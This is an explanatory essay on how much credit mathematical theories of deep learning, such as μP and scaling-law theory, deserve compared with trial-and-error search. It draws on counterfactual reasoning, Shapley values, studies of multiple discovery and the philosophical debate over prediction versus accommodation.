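# How to judge whether a theory deserves credit for a result that search or trial and error could have reached

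## What does it mean to credit a theory with a result about neural networks?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, and deep learning means setting those numbers by training the network on examples. Engineers found most deep learning methods by trial and error, but researchers credit some methods and findings to a mathematical theory of how networks learn. Such credit is hard to assess because someone with enough computers could often have reached the same result by trying many settings and keeping the one that worked.

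This became an open argument in spring 2026, when Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a mathematical science of training is taking shape. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with mechanics in physics. They gather five kinds of evidence: simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly; limits in which a network becomes infinitely wide or deep and its mathematics gets easier; simple laws that fit measurements of large networks; theories of the settings that engineers choose before training; and patterns that recur across very different networks. They want seven things from the finished theory, two of which bear directly on credit. It should make predictions that simple, repeatable measurements confirm, and it should be useful, for instance by sparing engineers much of the work of tuning.

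They acknowledge that this is far off, writing that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". The best-known practical success of deep learning theory is maximal update parametrization (μP), a theory-derived rule for changing learning rates and initial weights as a network gets wider. They concede that the theory does not fully explain how well even this rule works.

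LawrenceC (2026) was unpersuaded, writing in the LessWrong post *Quick Paper Review* that the main use of learning mechanics so far has been to produce more learning mechanics, most of which retrodicts phenomena, meaning that it derives from theory what people already knew. LawrenceC names μP as the notable exception, but qualifies this by saying that people can also reach such rules by experiment or by rough reasoning with a toy model. Deep learning engineers had also told the reviewer that academic theories of this kind had not helped them with large language models.

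Simon gives a different account of that last point. In *learning mechanics*, an interview that the AI company Imbue released alongside the paper, he said that the tuning technique built on μP "was used a lot around the GPT-4, GPT-5 era" and has since become part of how people think about scaling up. Neither side names a training run, and both statements could be true if engineers use a method derived from the rule without thinking of it as theory.

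Days later, LawrenceC partly retracted this criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. LawrenceC had attributed μP to the genius of one researcher, Greg Yang, but then learned that Yang's work built on earlier research at Google Brain on how signals travel through a network before training begins. That research already contained special cases of Yang's central theorem. So the field had at least one tradition with cumulative progress and falsifiable predictions that had been confirmed in practice, and LawrenceC wrote that this "deserves more credit than what I was giving the field". LawrenceC still thinks that theorists are far from explaining why trained networks do well on new data, why particular designs work, or which features a network will learn.

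### The basic vocabulary

A neural network might sort small photographs into ten classes, such as ships and frogs. Before training, its adjustable numbers (the weights) are random, so its answers are no better than guesses. During training, a program gives it labelled photographs, computes one number for how wrong its answers are (the loss), and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats this many thousands of times. The trained network is the same network with new weights, which make most of its answers right.

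The learning rate, usually written η, sets the size of the nudge. Each step follows the rule

new weight = old weight − η × slope,

where the slope is how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a slope of 2, the weight goes down by 0.2. If η is too small, training crawls. If it is too large, the steps overshoot and the loss can blow up. The engineer has to pick η beforehand, which makes it one of the hyperparameters, the settings that training itself does not adjust.

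In the sense that matters for the 2026 argument, a theory is a set of general principles from which one can derive statements about a network or its training, rather than fit them to data. For example, suppose that near its lowest point the loss is a parabola with curvature λ, so that at distance x from the bottom the loss is λx²/2 and the slope is λx. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then takes x to (1 − ηλ)x. The distance from the bottom therefore shrinks with each step if λ is below 2/η and grows if λ is above it. At a learning rate of 0.1, this gives a critical curvature of 20 without training a network.

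This number also appears in real networks. As Simon and colleagues recount, in 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks using the whole training set at every step and measured the sharpest curvature of the loss. They found that the curvature climbs to about 2/η and then hovers there. The parabola calculation gives this value, but it doesn't show that training will climb to it, and on a true parabola the weights would diverge if the curvature were above that value. Later theorists explained the hovering by accounting for how the curvature changes from place to place. So credit is mixed even for this tidy finding, because the behaviour was discovered by measurement, the constant came from a calculation much older than modern deep learning, and most of the explanation came afterwards.

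An atheoretic method reaches a result without using such principles. One example is a sweep, in which someone trains the photograph sorter ten times, with ten learning rates between 0.001 and 1, and keeps the best. Fitting a curve to measurements is also atheoretic in this sense, but some participants count it as theory. Neural scaling laws, for example, are fitted curves that show how a large network's loss falls as its builders add computing power, data or weights. Simon and colleagues list them among the ways theory already helps practice, although they also say that no existing framework can reliably predict the curves' exponents in advance across realistic settings. In the interview with Imbue, Simon proposes to "widen for a moment the idea of what theory is" to include fitted rules for hyperparameters as an early form of theory.

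Scaling laws are better regarded as something for a theory to explain, at least until somebody derives an exponent. If we used the wider definition and counted a fitted curve as theory, we would settle the question of credit before looking at a case, and we would be crediting theory with results from the very methods that sceptics contrast with it. The wider definition does have some merit, because a fitted exponent of almost exactly two strongly suggests that a reason exists, and a theorist can look for it.

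The philosopher Andrews raises the opposite worry, that no machine learning is free of theory, because any formal method of induction needs conceptual or theoretical resources to get started. This is fair up to a point, since whoever runs the sweep has already decided that the learning rate matters and that 0.001 to 1 is a sensible range. "Atheoretic" therefore describes how a particular result was reached, and cannot mean that the researchers began with no ideas.

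A baseline is the result that a simpler method, or one that uses no theory, gets on the same task. Suppose a sweep tries a range of learning rates, and the best one gives a network that labels 91 per cent of new photographs correctly, while a learning rate derived from theory gives 92 per cent. The theory has added one percentage point, and perhaps less, since a few more tries in the sweep might also have reached 92 per cent.

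### Evidence, difference and guidance

Crediting a theory with a result may mean taking the result as evidence that the theory's principles are true. This is evidential credit. The post *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a friendly response to Simon and colleagues a month later, gives an example. It argues that calculating a scaling exponent from theory would be valuable mainly as evidence for the theory, since anyone with the computing power can measure the number itself. The exponent has to sum up everything about the data, the network's design and the training procedure, so a theory that got it right would probably have the right concepts.

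The claim may instead be that without the theory, the result would have come later, required more resources or turned out worse. This is counterfactual credit, which LawrenceC disputes by pointing out that experiment leads to the same rules.

Finally, a theory may have guided the research by leading researchers to the question, measurement or method that produced the result. Simon and colleagues make this kind of claim for their solvable toy networks, which they value for revealing phenomena to look for in realistic ones. In *The point of deep learning theory (and this blog)*, the opening post of the blog Under the Assumptions, a deep learning theorist promises examples in which theory seems to have guided or refined practice, and separate ones in which it seems mostly to have organized what practitioners already knew.

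A theory can earn any one of these kinds of credit without the others. Suppose a laboratory finds that its photograph sorter trains a third faster when the initial weights are 0.3 times their usual size. Ada, who works there, has a theory of training from which she derives 0.3 as the best factor, and she writes this in a notebook that nobody else reads. Her colleague Ben, who has never heard of the theory, tries thirty factors, as he does with every new network, and also gets 0.3. The match is good evidence for Ada's theory, since a false theory would probably have predicted a different factor. But Ben would have found the result just as soon without the theory, so it earns only evidential credit.

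In a variation of the story, Ben reads Ada's theory, and it leads him to sweep the size of the initial weights, which he had never considered changing. The theory predicts that the best factor is 3, but Ben finds that it is 0.3, so the result counts against the theory. A colleague who always runs that sweep gets the same answer the same afternoon. The theory guided Ben, but its prediction was wrong, and the laboratory would have had the result just as soon without it.

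A theory can earn counterfactual credit without earning any other kind. Suppose Ada's theory has no bearing on initial weights, but its promise wins a grant that pays for the laboratory's computers. Ben ignores the theory, runs his usual sweep on the new machines, and finds the factor a year before the laboratory could otherwise have afforded to look. The theory earns counterfactual credit because the result would have come a year later without it, but it gave Ben no direction, and his result is no evidence for or against it. Counterfactual credit is therefore not the whole of the matter, since a theory can earn it without being right or even relevant.

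LawrenceC's change of mind is easier to follow if we separate these claims. If the simple derivation of μP was a reason to withhold credit in the review, it was still a reason three days later, and LawrenceC mentions it again in a footnote to the retraction. But the kind of credit at issue had changed, so one can accept both posts without contradiction. In the review, LawrenceC mostly considered whether the theory's absence would have made a difference. In the retraction, he gives credit for confirmed predictions, which is evidential, and for a tradition in which earlier theory led to later theory, which is closer to guidance.

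The complaint about retrodiction also combines several objections. A theory that only explains what people already know did not lead them to those facts or help them get there sooner. Whether the explanation is also weak evidence for the theory is a separate question. *Position: Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) raises a further objection about famous puzzles such as grokking, where a network suddenly starts to do well on new data long after it has memorized its training examples. The paper argues that in many prominent cases there is little evidence that the phenomenon occurs in real-world applications, so explaining such puzzles one at a time may be an inefficient way to make progress. This objection could apply even to a correct explanation.

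One commenter under the review argued that theory deserves credit even for its failures. In the commenter's view, if sophisticated theories of the learning process explain so little about the most advanced language models, then the missing explanation probably lies in the data, and it took good theory to show this. LawrenceC replied that a simple experiment had made the point in 2016 by showing that networks can learn to reproduce randomly assigned labels. There is nothing general to learn from such labels, so, LawrenceC argued, any account of why networks generalize must refer to what they are learning. (*The paper that killed deep learning theory*, which LawrenceC posted on 25 April 2026, is also about that experiment.) The reply appeals to counterfactual credit, since it leaves open whether the later theory is true and claims only that its lesson was already available with much less work.

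In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, funding depends on which claim a theory can support. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, argues for theoretical research by comparison with steam engines, where preventing disasters required a scientific understanding of the machine. A funder choosing between such research and more experiments needs to know what past theory contributed beyond what experiments would have found anyway. But if the funder hopes to rely on a theory in situations too dangerous to test, they need evidence that it is true, and a record of saving engineers time is a poor substitute for that evidence.

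## What does it mean that the result could have been reached without the theory?

LawrenceC objected to crediting the theory behind μP because people can also reach such rules by experiment. How much this reduces the theory's credit depends on what "can" means. It could mean that experiment would have succeeded eventually, given unlimited time and money, that it would have succeeded with about as much time and money as the theory took, or that somebody would have had the rule by about the same date anyway.

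If the claim is only that search could have reached the result in principle, it is nearly always true. A training recipe is a short list of numbers, which a computer stores to a limited number of digits, so a long enough search will eventually try the right list. This is true even when the search would be impractical. Suppose a recipe fixes twenty hyperparameters, and ten values of each are worth trying. That makes 10²⁰ combinations, and a laboratory that trained a million networks every second would need about three million years to try them all.

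A theory shouldn't lose credit just because search could in principle have reached the same result. That standard would deny credit to almost every theory that has produced a usable number. The exception would be a proof that no setting can achieve something, since no number of failed trials establishes that. The standard would also deny credit to search, because a good enough theorist could in principle have derived whatever engineers found by tuning.

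Cost and date are better candidates, but a result that is cheap to reach without theory may still come much later. A sweep costing a few hundred dollars might find the best value of some setting, but nobody may suspect for ten years that the setting matters. Or a company with a huge budget might find the answer by brute force in the same month as the theorist, at a thousand times the cost. Counterfactual credit has to include both, so we can define it as the delay plus the cost that the theory avoided.

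### Putting a number on the credit

To add a delay to a cost, we need to express both in money. If a result is worth b per year, then

credit = b × (date without the theory − date with it) + (cost of the other route − cost of the theory).

Suppose that at the start of 2022 a theorist derives a recipe that makes each large training run $100,000 cheaper. Without the theory, engineers would have found the same recipe by tuning at the start of 2024. The laboratory does ten large runs a year, so having the recipe two years earlier saves it $2 million. The engineers would have spent $400,000 on test runs, and the theorist's work cost $200,000. The credit is therefore $2 million + $400,000 − $200,000, or $2.2 million.

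The theory gets no credit for savings from 2024 onwards, however long the laboratory uses the recipe. It deserves substantial credit for the earlier savings even though tuning would have worked, but far less than the full $8 million the recipe will have saved by the start of 2030. If tuning would only have produced a rougher recipe that saves $80,000 a run, the theory also gets credit for $20,000 a run after 2024, until somebody closes the gap.

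Nobody can observe when the engineers would have succeeded without the theory, so the date has to be estimated, and the estimate should be an average over the possibilities. If tuning was equally likely to succeed in 2023 or in 2029, the theory saved either one year or seven, and the expected saving is four years. Later work can add to the time saved. If each discovery depends on the one before, making one a year early also brings the later ones forward by a year.

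### When either route would have been enough

Suppose the theorist derives the recipe in the same month that the engineers independently find it by tuning. Philosophers call such a result overdetermined, because more than one sufficient cause was present. The usual way to find out what a cause contributed is the "but for" test, which is to consider what would be lost without it. The laboratory would still have the recipe if only the theory or only the tuning were missing, so the test gives each of them zero credit, even though the recipe is valuable.

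The Shapley value gives a different answer. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it for dividing what a group achieves among its members. One imagines the contributors joining one at a time, notes how much each adds on joining, and averages over all the possible orders. Let the recipe be worth 1. If the theory joins first, it adds 1 and tuning then adds 0. If tuning joins first, it adds 1 and the theory adds 0. Each therefore gets (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, and the shares add up to the value of the recipe. For n contributors, the share of contributor i is

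φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves i out, |S| is the number of members in the group, and v is what a group can achieve by itself.

The post *the counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* deals with the opposite case, in which several organisations are all necessary for some benefit, so the "but for" test credits each with the whole benefit. The post argues that this only looks paradoxical, since their impact when acting together is still one benefit. A theory and a sweep can also both be necessary, if the theory shows which setting to vary and only the sweep can find its best value. The test then gives each a credit of 1, but the Shapley value gives each a half, as it did when neither needed the other.

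We can apply both measures to the recipe that theory produced in 2022 and tuning would have produced in 2024. If we ignore research costs and count years of use up to the start of 2030, the theory alone yields eight years and tuning alone yields six. If we count the theory first, it adds eight years and tuning adds none. If we count tuning first, it adds six years and the theory adds two. Averaged over the two orders, the theory adds five years and tuning adds three.

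| Case | "But for" test: theory, tuning | Shapley value: theory, tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough, same date | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Both are necessary | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Theory in 2022, tuning in 2024 (years of use to 2030) | 2, 0 | 5, 3 |

The "but for" test is suited to making decisions. A funder who knows that the engineers will keep tuning regardless should ask what a theorist would add, which in this case is getting the recipe two years sooner. But the funder must not test each route separately and act on both answers. If each route seems to add nothing because the other would also reach the recipe, the funder would cancel both the theory and the tuning and lose the recipe.

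The Shapley value works well for dividing a fixed sum, such as a prize, because the shares add up to the whole and equal contributors get equal shares. It is a poor guide to whether a theory was needed, and it changes with choices that have nothing to do with the theory. If fifty laboratories were tuning and we count each as a contributor, the theory's share of a tied result falls from 1/2 to 1/51. If we count years of use to 2040 instead of 2030, the theory's share in the last row doubles from five years to ten, while the "but for" answer stays at two years.

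The "but for" test is therefore the more useful of the two for the dispute about deep learning theory, provided we use it to ask how much later the result would have come without the theory and how many more resources it would have taken, not simply whether it would have existed. A theory can score zero on this test and still have value, since it may explain why the recipe works.

### How replaceable are discoveries?

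It is hard to estimate how much later a result would have come without the theory, but the history of science offers some evidence. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

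The sociologist Robert Merton later went further. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 hypothesis that all scientific discoveries "are in principle multiples", so that the ones made only once need explaining. The evidence includes the case of Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings remained unknown after his death until other people made them again. His case is about as close as history comes to an experiment that removes the discoverer. If Merton's hypothesis held everywhere and the second discovery always came quickly, no theory could deserve credit for more than bringing a result forward by a few years.

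But Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, also explains why multiple discoveries are weaker evidence of inevitability than they seem. Historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. The discovery was inevitable only if enough people were trying, and we don't know how many that was. If funders cut the number to avoid duplication, the discovery may not come at all in that period. Merton and Elinor Barber later examined 264 multiple discoveries in detail. Merton (1970), in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, reports that the discoverers fought over priority in 92 per cent of the cases before 1700 but in only 33 per cent of those from the first half of the twentieth century. He thinks scientists had come to expect that others would make the same discoveries. Because the sample contains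 only multiple discoveries, it can't show how common they are.

Estimating how common independent discovery is requires a count of all discoveries, including those that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics, of whom 63 per cent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. Only 1.2 per cent said this had already happened on their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project, that implies a risk of about 2.5 per cent per project. Hill and Stein got a similar figure, 2.9 per cent, for structural biology, where scientists deposit each protein structure in a shared database before they publish, so outsiders can see when two teams were working on the same structure. The rate for American patents is far lower, around 0.02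 per cent.

Clancy then asks what would happen if the first person gave up. If the chance that somebody else publishes the idea stays at 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent. A constant chance is a strong assumption, since an idea may get easier to find as related knowledge grows, or may be neglected as the field moves on. Still, long delays do happen. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years, and found at the end of the Cold War that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on similar problems.

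Important ideas are likely to be rediscovered sooner, at least when people can see in advance that they are important, because more people work on them. In Hill and Stein's main data, the most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is constant, the average wait is one divided by that chance. Raising the chance from 2.5 to 10 per cent therefore shortens the average wait from forty years to ten, and lowers the chance that an idea stays undiscovered for twenty years to 12 per cent.

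Everyone in deep learning knows that cheaper training is worth a lot of money, so many teams are looking for ways to achieve it. A theory that provides one has therefore probably saved less time than the theorist may believe. A theory is more likely to save decades when it draws attention to something whose importance nobody had noticed. Clancy suggests the same about science in general, where the discoveries most at risk of going unmade are those that turn out to matter but didn't look promising beforehand.

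In the LessWrong post *Leading The Parade*, John Wentworth makes a related argument about famous scientists. He thinks most of them were like someone walking at the front of a parade, who doesn't determine its route. He treats this as a matter of degree and asks how many years a discovery would have been delayed without them. A short delay is likely if someone else made the discovery earlier or at the same time, or if it came very soon after a new instrument or new data made it possible. Calculus is an example of the first case, since Newton and Leibniz both invented it.

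When Claude Shannon published his information theory, the main earlier work, by Nyquist and Hartley, was about twenty years old. As far as Wentworth knows, nobody had made significant progress towards Shannon's central ideas since then. No key tool or measurement had arrived in that time either. Wentworth guesses that Shannon was decades ahead of anyone else, but he also says that he has never seen a systematic study of how far ahead discoverers are, and that ten years could turn out to be near the top of the range.

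In 2024 Wentworth asked for more examples of discoveries that nobody else had been close to making, and offered special relativity, penicillin and the germ theory of disease as tentative candidates alongside information theory. People who replied brought up Gregor Mendel. Although he worked out his laws of inheritance about three decades before anyone else, biologists took notice of his work only around the time others rediscovered the laws, so genetics would probably have developed much as it did without him. What counts is therefore how much sooner the theory let people use the result, so a theorist who derives the right learning rate in 2022 but tells nobody until 2024 has saved no one any time in those two years.

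We can see how far ahead Mendel was because his work was neglected for so long. When a discovery is famous at once, rivals read about it and stop working on the problem. The historical record would then look the same whether they were six months or thirty years behind, so a list of discoveries with only one discoverer is bound to include some that someone else was about to make.

### Tracing a technology back to its sources

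In the 1960s two American studies approached the question of credit by tracing finished technologies back to the research behind them. One was the Defense Department's Project Hindsight (final report: Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, *Project HINDSIGHT*, 1969). Teams of specialists examined twenty weapon systems and major pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, for technology that earlier systems for the same job had lacked. They traced this technology back to 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. In 61 per cent of the events, the researchers had been aiming at a specific system requirement. Only a handful came from undirected research, meaning basic research done to extend knowledge and not to solve an assigned problem.

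The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, sponsored the other study. The IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced the origins of five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique). It concluded that all five originated in research with no practical mission. About 70 per cent of the events it traced were research of this kind.

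Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. Hindsight counted only contributions made after the Second World War, a window of about twenty years. Yet it found that some undirected research took twenty years or more to reach a weapon system, compared with about nine for basic research directed at an assigned problem. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. It found that 70 per cent of the non-mission events, but only 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones, had already happened twenty years before the innovation, so a twenty-year window would have missed most of the non-mission events.

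A rough calculation suggests that the window explains only part of the difference. Of 100 TRACES events, 70 are non-mission, and we can treat the other 30 as mission-oriented. A twenty-year window keeps 21 of the first group and about 19 of the second, so the non-mission share drops from 70 per cent to a little over half. That is a large drop, but the share is still far above a handful in 710. Hindsight's choice of comparison probably accounts for some of the rest, because it excluded any older science that a missile shared with its predecessor. The two studies also looked at different kinds of technology and sorted events into different categories.

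Each study's findings favored the kind of research that its sponsor paid for. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, sides with the Defense Department and calls the Foundation's studies very unscientific attempts to discredit Hindsight's results in advance. Lane may be right about the Foundation's motives, but that doesn't support the conclusion that basic science contributed little. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering itself states in the preface that Hindsight did not examine the role of basic science.

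Both studies also gave events equal weight in the totals, so in Hindsight the invention of the transistor counted for no more than a minor component. Neither study measured counterfactual credit, because they counted whatever people had used, even if a rival laboratory would have produced it a month later.

The judgment of μP also depended on the starting point. LawrenceC gave theory more credit after considering the work at Google Brain that came before Greg Yang's.

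People who make such judgments afterwards also know how things turned out, which makes the outcome seem more likely than it was. In an experiment the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some also read how the war ended, and different groups got different endings. People who read a particular ending generally judged it more probable than people who read none did.

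Hindsight can make a training recipe look easier to find than it was. Once everyone knows that the best initial weights are 0.3 times the usual size, it seems obvious that an ordinary sweep would have included 0.3, even if no engineer had thought of varying the initial weights. The engineers' tuning plan from before the discovery, with its settings, ranges and budget, is better evidence of what they would have found than their opinion afterwards.

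## When does a prediction earn more credit than an explanation given afterwards?

Hindsight distorts judgements of theories as well as of sweeps. A theorist who already knows that the best initial weights are 0.3 times the usual size can go back over a derivation that gave 3, change an assumption that could reasonably have been different, and get 0.3. The new derivation may be sound, but readers can't easily tell whether the theorist would have reached 0.3 without already knowing the answer.

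*State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus 2013) opens its survey of the philosophical debate with three scientists. The first predicts a result from her theory, then gets it in an experiment. The second runs the experiment first, then changes her theory to fit the result. The third does the same as the second but in secret, then announces the result as a prediction and repeats the experiment in public. The third scientist has deceived people, but if a theory gains as much support from fitting old results as from predicting new ones, her lie doesn't affect how well the evidence supports her theory.

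Philosophers say a theory accommodates a result when a scientist builds or adjusts the theory to fit a result already in hand. Predictivism is the view that a result supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory accommodated it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell held that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar".

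### From new facts to unused facts

Around 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes by their predictions. In his account, each programme has a hard core of principles that its members keep, and a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when results go against them. They may adjust the belt as long as each new version predicts some unexpected fact and some of those predictions come true. Lakatos considered a programme pseudoscientific to the extent that its new versions predict nothing new. LawrenceC's complaint that learning mechanics mostly explains results already known is similar.

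Lakatos's standard counts only new facts, so whether a fact supports a theory depends on when it was discovered. Astronomers knew long before Einstein that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity gives the right shift. By Lakatos's standard, relativity gets no credit for this, but it would have gotten a great deal if astronomers had discovered the extra shift after Einstein published. In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed a different test, which later philosophers refined into use-novelty. Evidence is use-novel if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, even if it was already known. Zahar thought Mercury's orbit passed, because Einstein had not built relativity to fit it.

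It is easier to check a date than to find out what a theorist had in mind. John Worrall made the test less psychological by asking whether the theorist needed the fact to construct the theory. In his example, the wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of each colour, so a physicist calculates the wavelength of sodium light from the bright and dark fringes it makes after passing through two slits. The theory with that wavelength then fits the fringes perfectly, but they support this version only if we already have other reasons to think that light is a wave. If the same wavelength also gives the right pattern for a single slit, that result supports the wave theory itself, because nobody needed it to set the wavelength.

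A theory can also pass Worrall's test with facts that were known long before it. For example, planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. This follows directly from Copernicus's idea that we watch them from a moving planet, whereas astronomers who put the earth at the centre had to add an extra circle to each planet's path and adjust it to fit the observations.

The critical curvature of 2/η does well by this standard. The parabola calculation leaves nothing to adjust, so it doesn't matter that the measurements came before the explanation. A fitted scaling law is more like the wavelength of sodium light. Its exponent comes from the measurements, which don't support any particular theory of why the loss falls that way.

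### Why fitting invites error

Patrick Maher's thought experiment shows why predictivism appeals to people. Someone watches 99 coin flips, writes down the apparently random sequence, and predicts that the next flip will be heads. Someone else writes down the same hundred outcomes before the first flip, and the first 99 come out as written. We have good reason to trust only the second person's prediction of the hundredth flip. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is about one in 630 billion billion billion, so that person almost certainly has a reliable method, even if we can't imagine what it is.

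Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober give a more practical reason, based on measurement error. A curve with enough adjustable numbers can pass through every data point, but it then fits the errors as well as the pattern and predicts new points badly, which is called overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny and Annie, who end up with the same data. Penny proposed her theory after seeing part of the data and accurately predicted the rest, while Annie saw all of it before proposing hers. Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

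Their argument relies on a statistical result by Hirotugu Akaike, who showed how to estimate how well a family of curves will predict new data:

score = log P(data given the best-fitting curve) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable numbers. Suppose a straight line with two adjustable numbers has a log probability of −12, and a wavy curve with eight has −9. The wavy curve fits better, but its score is −17 against the line's −14, so we should expect the line to predict better.

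This score also limits the argument for prediction. Hitchcock and Sober say that if we know both theories and can calculate their scores, it makes no further difference who predicted what. Douglas and Magnus add that the argument for prediction covers only the step from noisy data to a pattern, such as the true curve behind a scatter of points, and not the further step from the pattern to a theory that explains it.

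In deep learning, however, outsiders rarely know enough to judge a theory without its history. They can count the adjustable numbers in a published formula, but not the formulas that the theorist tried and dropped. Deborah Mayo discusses a study that compared many experiences in infancy, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting, and found several high correlations. With so many comparisons, some were likely to look impressive by chance. If a researcher checks 200 unrelated pairs and accepts any result that chance would produce one time in twenty, about ten pairs will pass.

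Mayo also shows that data can support a claim that was fitted to them. If a teacher averages a class's exam scores and reports the result as the class average, she has built her claim entirely from the data. The data still support it as strongly as data can, because the claim could hardly have fitted them if it were false.

### The case against predictivism

John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". A scientist who proposes a theory before seeing the data usually has some other reason to believe it. Keynes thought this reason, not the timing, makes the theory stronger, so a theory that was just a guess gains nothing from being proposed before the data were seen.

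Robin Collins argued in 1994 that whether a theory implies a result is a matter of logic, so it would imply the same result whoever invented it and for whatever purpose. He was objecting to a common argument for giving prediction more credit, that only a theory's truth could explain why it fits data nobody built it to fit. In his view, we need to explain only how the theorist came to choose a theory with that implication. Collins accepts that learning that a theory predicted its data can tell us something about the theory's structure, and so give us a further reason to believe it.

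David Harker wrote in 2008 that "it is time to leave predictivism behind". Douglas and Magnus report that he regards successful prediction as a fallible sign of explanatory power, and as unnecessary when we can judge that power directly. He also worries that even a weak form of predictivism may lead people to rank prediction above other signs that a theory is good.

Finnur Dellsén argues that accommodation, where a theory is fitted to a result already known, can provide better evidence for the theory than a successful prediction. A scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to obtain it, so data collected after the prediction are more likely to have been manipulated than data that came before the theory. This worry applies to deep learning even when everyone is honest. The exponent of a scaling law depends on which points a researcher includes in the fit, and a theorist who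 has already announced the exponent may find reasons that seem good for leaving out points that don't fit. Preregistration removes some of the freedom to choose points this way.

These objections, except Dellsén's, are mainly against strong predictivism, the claim that prediction is better in itself. Weak predictivism is the more modest claim that prediction is a sign of something else that matters, such as a reliable method or the absence of overfitting. Collins and Harker can accept much of this, and the philosopher Roger White calls it uncontroversial. The weak version is enough for an outsider assessing deep learning theory, because outsiders seldom see how a theorist arrived at a theory.

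The historical evidence has not settled the matter either. When Dmitri Mendeleev published his periodic table in 1869, he left gaps for undiscovered elements. By 1886, chemists had found three of them, gallium, scandium and germanium, with properties close to those he had predicted. The historian Stephen Brush concluded that these successful predictions helped win scientists over, although he had found that the timing of evidence made little difference to the reception of several physical theories, including general relativity. Eric Scerri and Worrall examined the episode in detail and disputed his conclusion. Mendeleev's table also organized the sixty or so elements that chemists already knew, and Douglas and Magnus judge that it remains unclear which achievement persuaded people.

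Even a clear answer would only show what persuaded chemists in the 1870s, and they may have been wrong to give the new elements extra weight. To judge how much weight a prediction deserves, we need to know how likely the result was without the theory.

### Exactness and surprise

The usual measure of how strongly a result E supports a theory is the likelihood ratio:

ratio = P(E given the theory) / P(E without the theory).

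Multiplying the odds that the theory is true by this ratio gives the new odds. If a theory had one chance in ten of being true, the odds were 1 to 9. A result with a ratio of 25 makes them 25 to 9, a probability of 74 per cent.

The ratio's denominator, the probability of the result "without the theory", depends on the kind of credit. For evidential credit, it is the probability of the result if the theory is false, averaged over the other explanations. For counterfactual credit, it is the probability a competent forecaster without the theory would have assigned to the result beforehand. This second ratio measures how much the theory improved the forecast, not how much time or money it saved.

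Suppose a laboratory wants to know how quickly its network's loss will fall as it adds data. The part of the loss that more data can remove is proportional to D^(−α), where D is the amount of data. If α is 0.5, ten times as much data cuts this part to 32 per cent of its original size. A theorist derives that α lies between 0.48 and 0.52, and the laboratory then measures 0.50.

| What the theory predicted | Forecaster without the theory | P(E given the theory) | P(E without it) | Ratio |
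|---|---|---|---|---|
| α between 0.48 and 0.52 | Spreads belief evenly from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 25 |
| α between 0.48 and 0.52 | Fits a trend, with 60% spread evenly over that interval | 1 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| Only the sign of α | Thinks either sign equally likely | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |

An exact prediction earns credit only for the part that other methods could not have supplied. It is impressive compared with a forecast made with no knowledge, but when fitting a trend already gives most of the answer, it adds less than a correct guess of the sign.

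The realistic alternative to a theory's prediction is a forecast made by fitting a trend. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the size of the planned model. The forecast gets less certain the further it goes beyond the small runs, and having to estimate the floor below which the loss cannot fall adds to the uncertainty. A theory therefore has more room to earn counterfactual credit when the planned model is far larger than any the laboratory can afford to test.

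The theorist can still earn the full factor of 25 if she put α in the interval without using the small runs, even if she already knew about them. The trend-fitter gave that interval a probability of 4 per cent before the small runs and 60 per cent afterwards, so those runs favoured it by a factor of 15. If she didn't use them, they count as evidence for the theory, and she earns 15 from them and 1.67 from the large run, which multiply to 25. If she chose the interval to match the small runs, she earns only the 1.67. Use-novelty therefore makes a large difference to the evidential credit, but the counterfactual credit is 1.67 in both cases, because the laboratory had the small runs anyway.

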